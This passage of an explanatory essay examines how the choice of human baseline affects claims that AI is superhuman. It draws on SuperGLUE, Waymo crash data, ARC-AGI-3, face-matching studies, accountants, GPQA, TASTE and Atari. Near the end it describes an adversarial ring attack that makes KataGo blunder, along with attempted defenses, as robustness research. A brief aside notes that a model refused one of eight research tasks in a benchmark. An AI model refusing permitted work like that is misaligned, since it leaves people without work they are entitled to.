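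Culture explains some of the errors. For a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the models' estimates correlated at about 0.6 with the real results. For a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was close to zero. Romero and colleagues therefore argue that the method fails predictably. Most people live outside the English-speaking West, so the method fails where the extrapolation matters most.

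The logarithm also magnifies errors in p on hard questions, which are the ones a claim of superhuman ability depends on. When the true p is 50%, an error of 3 points changes the level by less than 0.03. When the true p is 2%, an estimate of 5% lowers the level from 1.7 to 1.3, and an estimate of 0.2% raises it to 2.7. The scale is a clear way to state a claim, but current estimates of p are too poor to support one.

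Even with perfect estimates, the world's population would be a lenient comparison group for many purposes because it includes babies and people with cognitive decline. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that educated, healthy adults may be harder to beat.

### How crowdworkers made language models look superhuman

SuperGLUE is a set of ten tests of English language understanding, released in 2019 with a public ranking of AI systems. The ranking included a human baseline, which by 2023 had slipped to eighth place. The best systems beat it on six of the ten tests, and many people concluded that they were superhuman at understanding language. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, investigated where the human scores had come from. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

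For six of the tests, SuperGLUE hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers practiced on 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real questions. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The baseline was therefore stricter in one respect than it appeared, because it pooled the answers of the better half of the workers. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, researchers averaged individual scores, so the single "human" row in the ranking mixed the two methods.

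Other features made the humans easier to beat. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 questions, while the systems answered all 3,245. The best of the top five systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the same people might have scored from 83% to 95% on the full test. Low pay on some of the tests may also have lowered the human scores.

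The answer keys also contained mistakes. One question asks what causes a change in an object's motion, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Anyone who answers consistently gets one of them wrong. According to another key, it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, although the passage recommends it as a substitute for shampoo. A system trained on thousands of examples from the same source can learn the key's quirks, but a crowdworker who has seen 30 examples is unlikely to.

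Declerck and colleagues cite an earlier study by Nangia and Bowman that supports this explanation. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which five people all agreed, the humans gained an average of more than 3 points on the systems. Declerck and colleagues also asked 25 people at a language technology conference a few of the word-meaning questions. According to the answer key, "line" has the same meaning in "a dedicated line" as it does when a line goes dead during a phone call, but 14 of the 25 disagreed.

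A low human score on an easy task suggests this kind of fault. If fluent readers get nearly a fifth of true-or-false questions about a short passage wrong, as they did on one SuperGLUE test, the tester should check the questions and the recruitment before concluding anything about reading. The audit undermined the claim that the systems of 2023 read better than people, but Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that it did not show the reverse. It has no bearing on today's much stronger models.

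### The average driver and the attentive driver

Most drivers have a license but don't drive for a living, so the average driver is the obvious lay baseline for a driverless car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, made this comparison using more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (reported by Fortune in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

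The human baseline in this case is a crash rate from ordinary traffic, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A car could beat that rate and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo's earlier research used a stricter comparison, a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) tested this model in simulations of real fatal crashes. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

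The attentive driver is not strictly a human baseline, because no group of people took the test and nobody is alert all the time. The simulations also begin when a crash is already close, so they don't measure how well a driver avoids getting into danger.

A large enough lead over the average driver makes the choice of baseline less important. Waymo's crash rate is 18% of the average. Suppose that always paying attention would prevent 60% of the average driver's injury crashes. An attentive driver's rate would then be 40% of the average, more than twice Waymo's. Attention would have to prevent 82% of crashes for that driver to match Waymo. A car at 70% of the average rate would beat the average driver but clearly lose to the attentive one.

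A city that wants fewer injuries should compare robotaxis with the average driver, as long as the taxis replace a cross-section of its current drivers. A careful, sober person choosing between a robotaxi and their own car would learn more from a comparison with an attentive driver.

### What ARC-AGI-3 means by human

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test general intelligence. The player sees a grid of colored cells, is told neither the rules nor the goal, and has to work out both by trying things. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols. A lay baseline suits this test well, since nobody has training in the games and the claim is about people's general ability to learn.

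*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that about ten members of the public tried each game, once, at a testing center in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if there was an even number of people. An AI system's score for a level is the baseline divided by the system's own number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%.

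This baseline is higher than the median person's performance, because people who gave up or ran out of time don't count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. At the last level of a game that 42% of players finish, the median finisher is ahead of about 79% of everyone who tried. In one game only two of 14 players finished, so the baseline for its last level would come from the slower of those two, who still did better than the other 12. On the early levels, which most people complete, the baseline is much closer to the median for all players.

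The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game is solvable by some untrained people, not that a typical person would score 100%. When the test came out, The Decoder, a technology news site, warned that the percentages for humans and machines were not on the same scale.

The baseline at that time was the second-best player. ARC Prize later replaced it with the median, partly because one lucky early choice could decide who came second. Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 60 and 70 actions, and an AI system takes 40. The system scores (25/40)², or 39%, against the second-best player and 100% against the median. ARC Prize reported that its changes to the scoring raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but leading models were then scoring below 1%, and the choice of baseline matters much more for a system near the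 top of the scale.

The players were not a representative sample either. They varied in age, income and education, but ARC Prize did not control for demographics, and all of them were able and willing to spend 90 minutes at a testing center in San Francisco.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in the adapted setup in November (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% in the standard setup (ARC Prize, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

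The setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from turn to turn. In one game described in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, completed all six once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had solved it. People at the testing center could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with them.

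With that setup, there is a strong case that AI is superhuman compared with this lay baseline. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The selection of games also favored people, because the foundation revised or dropped any that fewer than two players could solve. In the face identification tests, by contrast, the researchers deliberately kept pairs that people found hard.

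A system can still score 100% without matching the baseline on every level. ARC Prize describes 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level, but a level can earn up to 115%, so a high score on one level can make up for a low score on another. In a five-level game, where later levels count for more, a system that earned 115% on the first four levels could take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%.

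The score also doesn't show that AI plays better than the best people. The foundation has a separate record of the fewest actions any first-time player took on each level, but the official score doesn't use it, and the cap hides how far ahead of the median a system is. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score counts only actions in the game, not thinking. A model can therefore do any amount of computation between moves, while people had at most 30 minutes per game. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra's result proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of what people have to learn in real life doesn't.

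## Comparing with trained professionals

A professional baseline is the right choice when an AI system would replace professionals or check their work. The buyer wants to know whether the system does better than whoever does the task now, and that person isn't always a professional. For example, a café owner who does the accounts herself could benefit from software that a bookkeeper would easily beat.

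Professionals in the same field usually vary widely, so a claim that an AI system beats them should specify their credential, seniority and specialty, and how much recent practice they had at the exact task. Suppose a law firm wants to know whether an AI system can translate Japanese patents into English. A translation certificate shows only that its holder once passed an exam, perhaps on newspaper articles. First-year translators would set a lower bar than those in their fifteenth year, and the right choice depends on which of them translates the patents now. An excellent translator of novels may not know the English names of many gearbox parts. A patent specialist who has spent five years managing other translators may do worse than a junior colleague who translates patents every day.

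### Passport officers did no better than students

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people who do a task every day for years are good at it. The participants were officers at the Sydney Passport Office who had been in the job for more than eight years on average, and nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces.

In one test, students presented ID cards to 30 officers at their desks. For ten seconds, the officer's screen showed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one. Officers wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of the valid ones. Real passport checks are probably harder, because the valid photographs in the test were only a few days old. Each fraudulent photograph also came from a group of just 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can search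 for a close double.

Two years later, White and colleagues gave officers and untrained students the same 84 pairs of photographs. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, although the officers took much longer. On a standard test of face matching, officers averaged 79.2%, compared with a published average of 81.3% for 194 members of the general population. The officers saw each pair in the standard test for only six seconds, on a shared screen, which may have lowered their scores. But a time limit can't explain the result on the 84 pairs, because everyone worked through those at their own pace.

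Years of service did not predict accuracy on any of the three tests. The correlations were −0.24, almost exactly zero and −0.11. With about 30 officers, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.37 to be statistically significant, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit from experience, but none of the estimates suggests one. White and colleagues suggest this is because officers rarely get feedback. An officer who accepts an impostor's photograph usually never hears about it. Before relying on years of experience, a tester should ask whether people in that job find out when they are wrong.

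*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) used a task that passport staff do about 60 times a day, in case the officers had been unused to laboratory tests. Software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's, and participants had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was among them. The 24 ordinary passport staff got 48.1% right, and 48 untrained people got 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners from the same organization, who investigate suspected fraud, got 69.1%.

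A program that scored 60% on this task would beat the non-specialist passport staff but lose to the specialists. The study doesn't show why the specialists were better. They had more training and probably more feedback, but people with a talent for faces may also have been more likely to stay in the role.

*Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies found bank tellers, security staff and police officers were also about as accurate as students. The paper's own sample of 1,600 Australian police employees scored close to the public average on two of three standard tests and above it on the third. The passport office's specialist examiners were far better than untrained people, so some professionals are very good at comparing faces, but their job titles alone aren't enough to identify them.

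If a passport office is considering replacing its officers with software, the officers' poor scores are the right baseline. The office should test a random sample of its officers, including the weak ones. A claim that software performs at "expert level" is different, because it implies that the people it matched were experts. To support that claim, testers should also give the test to untrained people, because beating professionals who score no better than the public doesn't show expert-level performance.

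A tester who needs skilled professionals can screen them beforehand with questions that have known answers and don't appear in the main test. The tester should set the pass mark in advance and report how many people failed. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the baseline represents the whole profession or only its stronger members.

### Twelve accountants against Claude

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a comparison with 12 junior accountants hired by the company Mercor. All were certified public accountants (CPAs, the US license), with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked through four month-end closes, which involve finalizing a company's accounts for the month. For each close, they had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. The tasks were simplified versions of ones from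 Mercor's accounting benchmark.

The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models scored below the accountants' average.

Licensed accountants averaged only 37%, partly because of how the tasks work. Mercor originally designed them to defeat AI models, and its task writers added requirements that were realistic but easy to overlook. One mistake could also make several figures wrong. Suppose the finished table has ten figures, and seven of them depend on one unpaid invoice mentioned in an email. An accountant who misses the invoice and does everything else correctly gets 30%. In an office, a colleague might have mentioned the invoice.

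Claude cost $0.21 for each scoring criterion it met, and the accountants cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. The accountants' figure reflects their errors as well as their wages. If they had met every criterion in the same number of hours, they would have cost about $3.80 per criterion, or 18 times as much as Claude.

Mercor has a commercial interest in this subject because it recruits professionals to work on AI projects and sells data to companies that develop AI. Barton argues that some benchmark tasks have become so demanding that many experts need tens of hours to build one, which is also an argument for buying tasks from a company like Mercor. But Barton also gives most of the reasons for caution mentioned here, and says the company considered not publishing the results because people might misinterpret them. Mercor's interest makes an independent repeat more valuable, but it isn't a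 good reason to disbelieve the scores.

Barton's headline is that AI now outperforms junior accountants, but the browser tab title, "Frontier Models Outscore CPAs", omits "junior". Is that omission justified?

For these four tasks, it probably is. The task writers expected juniors to average 30% and mid-level accountants 55%. The 12 participants scored much closer to 30%, so "junior" seems a fair description despite their licenses. Nobody tested mid-level accountants, but they would have to score far higher than the task writers' estimate to come near 100%. Very good accountants might score that high, and beating 12 people is weak evidence about the best in the profession.

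Generalizing from these tasks to accounting as a whole is much harder to justify. Claude's 20 attempts were repeats of the same four tasks, so they show that it was consistent, not that it could do 20 different tasks. All four were month-end closes, with clear instructions and the necessary files supplied. The accountants had no clients to talk to, no colleagues to consult and no prior knowledge of the company. Barton acknowledges that the tasks tested what AI is best at, such as following detailed instructions, and that the results don't mean accountants are replaceable. A firm could reasonably conclude from the results that it should try Claude on its month-end closes, but it would learn little about whether Claude could run an audit or get a missing receipt from a reluctant client.

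Tests of broader work have been less one-sided. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and graders compared work by AI and by human experts without knowing which was which. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that the best model of 2025 equaled or beat the experts on just under half of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, but when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. That standard isn't strictly a human baseline, because employees may sometimes miss it too, but it is close to what an employer would require before giving the work to a machine.

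### Specialists and skilled outsiders on the same test

GPQA, a 2023 test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, has two human baselines that show how much specialty matters. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the question's field got 65% right. Equally educated people from other fields got 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

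The best AI model at the time scored 39%, which was higher than highly educated people with web access but far lower than the specialists. The claim "AI beats PhDs at science" would therefore have been true only with the non-specialists as the baseline.

Rein and colleagues included outsiders with search engines in GPQA to check that people couldn't simply look up the answers. The outsiders' score is a poor standard for a system meant to replace a chemist, since no laboratory would give a chemist's work to someone without the training. But the score does help show whether a clever person without the training could tell if the system's answer was right, and on GPQA they usually couldn't.

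The specialists' score rises from 65% to 74% if mistakes they later recognized themselves are left out. The lower figure is easier to beat, so a developer who wants to claim a superhuman result has a reason to report it alone. Which figure is the better baseline depends on how the work is organized. If one person's answer goes straight to the client, slips are part of that person's performance and 65% is fairer. If specialists normally get a second look before anyone acts on their answer, 74% is closer to what the system would replace.

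Models have since passed both. This took about a year, according to Margondai and colleagues, who also quote the conclusion of Stanford's 2026 AI Index that leading models "meet or exceed human capabilities" on PhD-level science questions. AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94.3% in February 2026.

The difference between 94.3% and 65% does not measure the size of the lead, because the two scores come from different sets of questions. The 94.3% comes from GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions that the specialists who checked them generally got right and most outsiders got wrong. Selecting questions this way raises the specialists' score on the subset and lowers the outsiders'. A fair comparison needs both scores from the same questions, preferably with specialists who had no part in choosing them.

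### When experts supply the answer key

Many professional judgments have no correct answer independent of experts' preferences, at least not when the professional has to make them. An editor choosing between two manuscripts, for example, can't yet know which will be the better book. Researchers who test AI on such judgments often treat experts' choices as the correct answers, so "human performance" means how often one expert agrees with another.

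*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares AI systems with human researchers at judging AI safety research proposals. An AI system sees two proposals and has to pick the one that an experienced safety researcher preferred. The best model as of August 2026, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used a single researcher's preference as the correct answer for each pair of proposals. They kept a pair only if that researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points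 apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

These filters were necessary because the researchers' initial preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for strong-confidence preferences after discussion, and the two-point gap raised it further. Some disagreements came from simple errors, such as misreading a proposal. Others were more fundamental, with researchers expecting different results from the same technique or giving different weight to importance and novelty. The 77% therefore measures agreement on relatively clear cases, and would be lower for proposals that are hard to compare.

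The estimate is also indirect, because for many of the pairs no second researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the person supplying the answer, and checked which score was higher. On the 50 pairs where a direct comparison was possible, agreement was 83%. Fable 5 got 60% when it saw both proposals side by side, and 58% when it scored them one at a time, as the researchers did.

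How good would a researcher's judgment have to be to produce 77% agreement? Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher identifies it with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives q ≈ 0.87. On these assumptions, a system that always picked the better proposal would score only 87%, because the answer key would be wrong about the other 13%.

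Assuming independence is generous, though, because the ten researchers came from two organizations in the same small field and may share the same enthusiasms. If a fashionable technique led all of them to prefer the worse proposal in 20 pairs out of 100, a model that matched their preferences perfectly would score 100%, while one with perfect judgment would score 80%. A model that scored above 77% on TASTE would have shown that it could predict a researcher's preferences better than a colleague could, but showing that it was better at choosing research would require evidence from outside the group.

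Low scores can also be hard to interpret. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. But it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four right of the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may therefore come from judging proposals on directness, which a developer might be able to fix.

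Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on TASTE, even though both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. There are at least two possible explanations. The models may be bad at judging safety research, or they may have consistent preferences that differ from those of these ten people. We can't distinguish between these explanations using TASTE, because nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

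Baig and colleagues mention some other studies that measure research judgment against the results of later experiments. Experts can be wrong on such a test, so it can show that a system is better than they are.

Doing the same for TASTE would take a lot of time and money. Its 92 pairs draw on 50 proposals, modeled on projects that take one or two researchers four months and up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, carrying out all 50 would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing. Someone would then have to judge which project in each pair had added more to the field's knowledge.

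## Comparing with the best individuals

Calling an AI system superhuman without naming a comparison group implies that no person does better, which is how Morris and colleagues define the word. Testing that claim requires comparing the system with the top performers, because a system can beat the median professional and still lose to many other professionals, as the best algorithm in the 2018 face study did.

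The best individuals are also the right comparison when one excellent result can serve everyone. A foundation that funds vaccine research needs one very good design more than a thousand average ones, so it should ask whether an AI system can outdo the best designers. The results of most work can't be shared this way. If an automatic piano tuner does better than a concert hall's own tuner, it doesn't matter to the hall that a few people elsewhere would do better still.

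The best people at a task are often hard to identify. Chess and Go players have ratings based on many games, but there is no world ranking of bookkeepers. Top performers are also expensive to test. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, explain that top poker professionals expect to be paid as much as they could win at high-stakes tables, and that a match has to last several weeks because luck affects the results so much.

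Comparing one program with another is cheaper, but it provides less evidence about how either compares with people. Provost and colleagues call their company's poker program superhuman, mainly because it beat Slumbot, the winner of a 2018 computer competition, by 19.4 big blinds (a standard bet) per hundred hands. For reference, they note that strong professionals win about 5. But professionals win that much against other people, and Slumbot has weaknesses that a good opponent can exploit. Comparing the program with professionals on this measure would require knowing how much professionals win against Slumbot.

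### How researchers choose super-recognizers

Where no ranking exists, researchers have to find the best people themselves, and the result depends on the rule they use. *When two fields collide* (Bate, Portch and Mestry, 2021) reviewed 25 papers on super-recognizers. Twenty used the same test of memory for faces. Only 11 used a test of face perception, although comparing two photographs side by side requires hardly any memory.

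A common cutoff is two standard deviations above the average, which about one person in 44 would pass if scores follow a bell curve. Bate and colleagues call this cutoff "somewhat arbitrary". They also suspect the average is too low. People who volunteer for screening may hope for a job or recognition, and some have practiced on public versions of the tests. The ordinary participants whose scores set the average get the same reward however well they do.

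Dunn and colleagues measured how much the rule matters by applying two rules to their 1,600 police employees' scores on three tests. The strict rule required a score more than 1.7 standard deviations above the public average on every test, and 15 people met it. The weak rule required only that a person's three scores average that high, and 54 people met it, including the 15.

Many weeks later, 38 of the 54 took further tests, including 11 who had met the strict rule. One test was the passport task described earlier, in which people look for an applicant among eight similar faces. The strict group got 73.4% right and the weak group 65.4%. Because the weak group includes the strict one, the 27 people who met only the weak rule must have averaged about 62%. The passport office's specialist examiners had scored 69.1% on this task. A program that scored 70% would beat the average super-recognizer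 under the weak rule but not under the strict one. The choice of rule mattered less on the other face-matching tests, where the strict group led by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 2018 face study used a much looser rule for choosing super-recognizers. Ramon and Vowels point out that it accepted people who had scored "above average on any previously reported test". About half of all people score above average on any one test, and someone who takes three unrelated tests has a 7 in 8 chance of doing so at least once. Scores on face tests are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but still more than half. The 13 people in the study may have been far better than the rule required, but the rule did not ensure this, so an algorithm that beat their median of 0.83 had not necessarily beaten exceptional people.

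Strict laboratory criteria can miss some of the best people. Ramon and Vowels analyzed results from 270 Berlin police officers on three laboratory tests and five tests made from authentic police material. The 68 officers who met the laboratory criteria did better as a group on all five police tests, but some of the others also did exceptionally well. Ramon and Vowels then used a computer model to predict from the police test results which officers were among the 68. Its accuracy, adjusted for the unequal group sizes, was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

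A baseline of only those 68 would leave out some strong competitors and could be too easy to beat. It might also miss the best officers in Berlin, because the researchers had invited the entire force of nearly 18,000. Ramon helped develop the police tests and so has an interest in showing that laboratory tests are not enough, but the officers' scores are public, so others can check the analysis.

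The police tests would not fairly compare these officers with every algorithm, because the test designers chose wrong faces that an open-source algorithm had mistaken for the right one. That helps a police force find officers who can catch such mistakes, but it puts that algorithm, and probably similar ones, at a disadvantage.

### Why the top score is too high

The simplest way to build a top-performer baseline is to test a group and take the highest score. This usually overstates the best person's ability, because the highest score probably reflects luck as well as skill.

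Take ten people who each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and give them a test of 100 questions. By chance alone, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points.

The highest of ten values from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean score of 80 and a standard deviation of 4, the expected top score is about 86. An AI system that gets 84% of such questions right on average is better than all ten people, but on a single test it would score below the top person about two times in three.

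The bias increases with the number of people and decreases with the length of the test. With 100 people of the same ability, the expected top score would be close to 90%. With ten people and 1,000 questions, it would be about 82%.

The remedy is to select people on one test and compare them with the AI system on another. In this example, the winner of the first test would average 80% on the second. Real people do differ in ability, so a real winner would usually keep part of the lead. If half the variation in scores comes from ability and half from luck, someone who beats the group's average by 10 points on the first test will beat it by about 5 on the second.

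Dunn and colleagues selected people this way, as did Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*. Of their 37 super-recognizers, 24 had scored at least two standard deviations above average on all three screening tests. The study compared people with algorithms on a separate test, which used 20 difficult pairs of photographs from an international proficiency test for forensic laboratories. The average AUC was 0.91 for forensic examiners, 0.88 for super-recognizers, 0.88 for ten neural networks and 0.76 for novices. The differences among the first three groups were not statistically significant, so the test gave no good reason to call those networks, which are now several years old, superhuman compared with the best people.

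Who counts as best also depends on the measure. The super-recognizers took 1.1 hours on average and the examiners 8.7 hours, so the super-recognizers did far better per hour. But many of the super-recognizers' errors were confident judgments that two different people were the same person, and the examiners made no errors of that kind. Ranking people by speed and overall accuracy might favor the super-recognizers, even though their typical mistake could help convict an innocent person.

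### The best attempt on each task

A baseline can also combine the best results of different people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this to measure how well AI systems design experiments in AI research. Each of its eight tasks sets a research problem, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The person or AI system being tested decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI system writes the code. Each person or AI system tested can use up to 40 hours of computing on one specialized chip.

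The main measure is how much computing it takes to reach a given result. If the human baseline needs 20 hours of computing and a model needs 10, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its lead in the quality of the final result was smaller. It averaged 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1.

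The human baseline came from 24 researchers with experience relevant to their tasks. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt counted. There were 24 attempts in total, so it seems that each researcher did one task and the baseline combines the results of eight different people. Similarly, the sum of the winning scores from each event in a decathlon would almost certainly be higher than the champion's total, because no athlete wins all ten events.

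The baseline may even combine different people within one task. Jaffe and Sherburn explain in an appendix that they use the least compute any attempt needed to reach each level of performance. If one researcher starts fast and then gets stuck, while another starts slowly and finishes with the best result, the baseline includes both the fast start and the best finish.

Luck raises the baseline further. If three equally good researchers attempt a task, the best of their three results will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above what each of them usually achieves. Opus 5.5 had no such advantage, because its score is an average over six attempts at each task (it refused to do one of the eight tasks). The model's win is more impressive because its typical attempt was compared with the humans' best.

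A laboratory wouldn't know in advance which researcher would do best, but it could approximate this baseline by paying three researchers to attempt each task and keeping the best result. At the study's average of $9,123 per human attempt, that would cost about $27,000 per task, compared with $282 for one attempt by Opus 5.5.

This is good evidence that, on tasks like these, Opus 5.5 typically does better than the best of a few experienced researchers. It doesn't show that the model designs experiments better than the best researcher in the world, because the comparison was with the best of only two or three qualified people, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, clear feedback, which much real research lacks.

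### Champions and world records

Competitive games make it easier to find the best people because players' earlier results identify the champions. A match against a champion therefore avoids the bias of taking the top score from the test itself. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and won four. One of its moves, Move 37, "defied centuries of conventional wisdom", according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers.

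Five games are not many, though. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four. The top-rated player at the time was Ke Jie, not Lee, and a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke in all three games of a match in 2017. The claim that AlphaGo was stronger than any human player rests on both matches and on its many games against other professionals.

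On Atari video games, the choice of person changed the verdict completely. AI researchers have long used about 60 of these games as a test, and for years their standard human baseline was the performance of one professional games tester. They converted a program's score on each game to a percentage:

(program's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

where the random score is what a player gets by pressing buttons at random. A program above 100% has beaten the tester.

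Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, looked up the human world records for 58 of the games. The median record was about 4,400% on this scale. For example, if random play earns 100 points in a game, the tester 1,100, a program 2,100 and the record holder 44,100, the program scores 200% compared with the tester but covers less than 5% of the distance from random play to the record. These two percentages are roughly the medians for Rainbow, a leading program of the time.

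Toromanoff and colleagues found that differences in playing time explained little of the gap. Researchers usually stopped a program after 30 minutes, while people had set their records over several hours. In some games a skilled player never dies, so the score grows with time. When the researchers removed the limit, the median for their own improved program rose from 2.8% of the record to 3.1%, and the number of games in which it beat the record rose from one to four.

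Programs later passed the usual human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, and researchers called this superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objected that the programs were still far from superhuman and should have to beat the human world records to qualify.

Comparing a program with the human record is the right test of a claim that no person has ever scored higher. But a record is also the most extreme case of the top-score bias, because it is the highest score from everyone's attempts over decades, and its holder may have reached it only once. Toromanoff and colleagues, by contrast, averaged each program's score over 100 games. To find out whether a program plays better than the record holder, a tester would compare their averages, or compare the record with the program's best score from a similar number of attempts. The same bias can favor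 the program when researchers train it and then report the score of its best version, a common practice that Toromanoff and colleagues criticize.

### Losing to a weaker player

A system can beat every champion in normal play and still lose to a much weaker opponent. Burden's imaginary chess computer is one example, and KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is a close real-world counterpart. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses. That program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo ran at settings that make it stronger than any human player.

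The attacking program tricked KataGo into serious mistakes rather than playing Go well. In its most effective attack, KataGo forms a ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts learned to do this without a computer's help and could beat KataGo consistently. Novices can easily learn to defend against it.

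Fixing the weakness turned out to be difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of its games.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defense for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched about a thousand times as much as it needs to for superhuman play.
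- They also trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

KataGo is superhuman if that means it gets better results than any person against opponents who play normally. The claim that no person can beat it was false, at least for the versions researchers had tested by 2024. A match against a champion would probably not have revealed this, because champions try to win by playing good moves and have only a few games to discover that a strange strategy works better.

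For many uses, only performance under normal conditions matters. Someone who uses KataGo to analyze their own games is barely affected by the ring attack. But a bank that buys a fraud detection system will face people who search for its weaknesses and repeat whatever works. The bank should give skilled testers plenty of time and unlimited attempts, and judge the system by the worst failures they find as well as by its average accuracy.

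### Results that nobody had achieved

Sometimes the record of past attempts can serve as the baseline, so nobody has to take a test. If many excellent mathematicians have failed to solve a problem, a system that solves it has outperformed all of them on that problem. Since every human score is zero, there is no ceiling effect, and luck can't have inflated the baseline.

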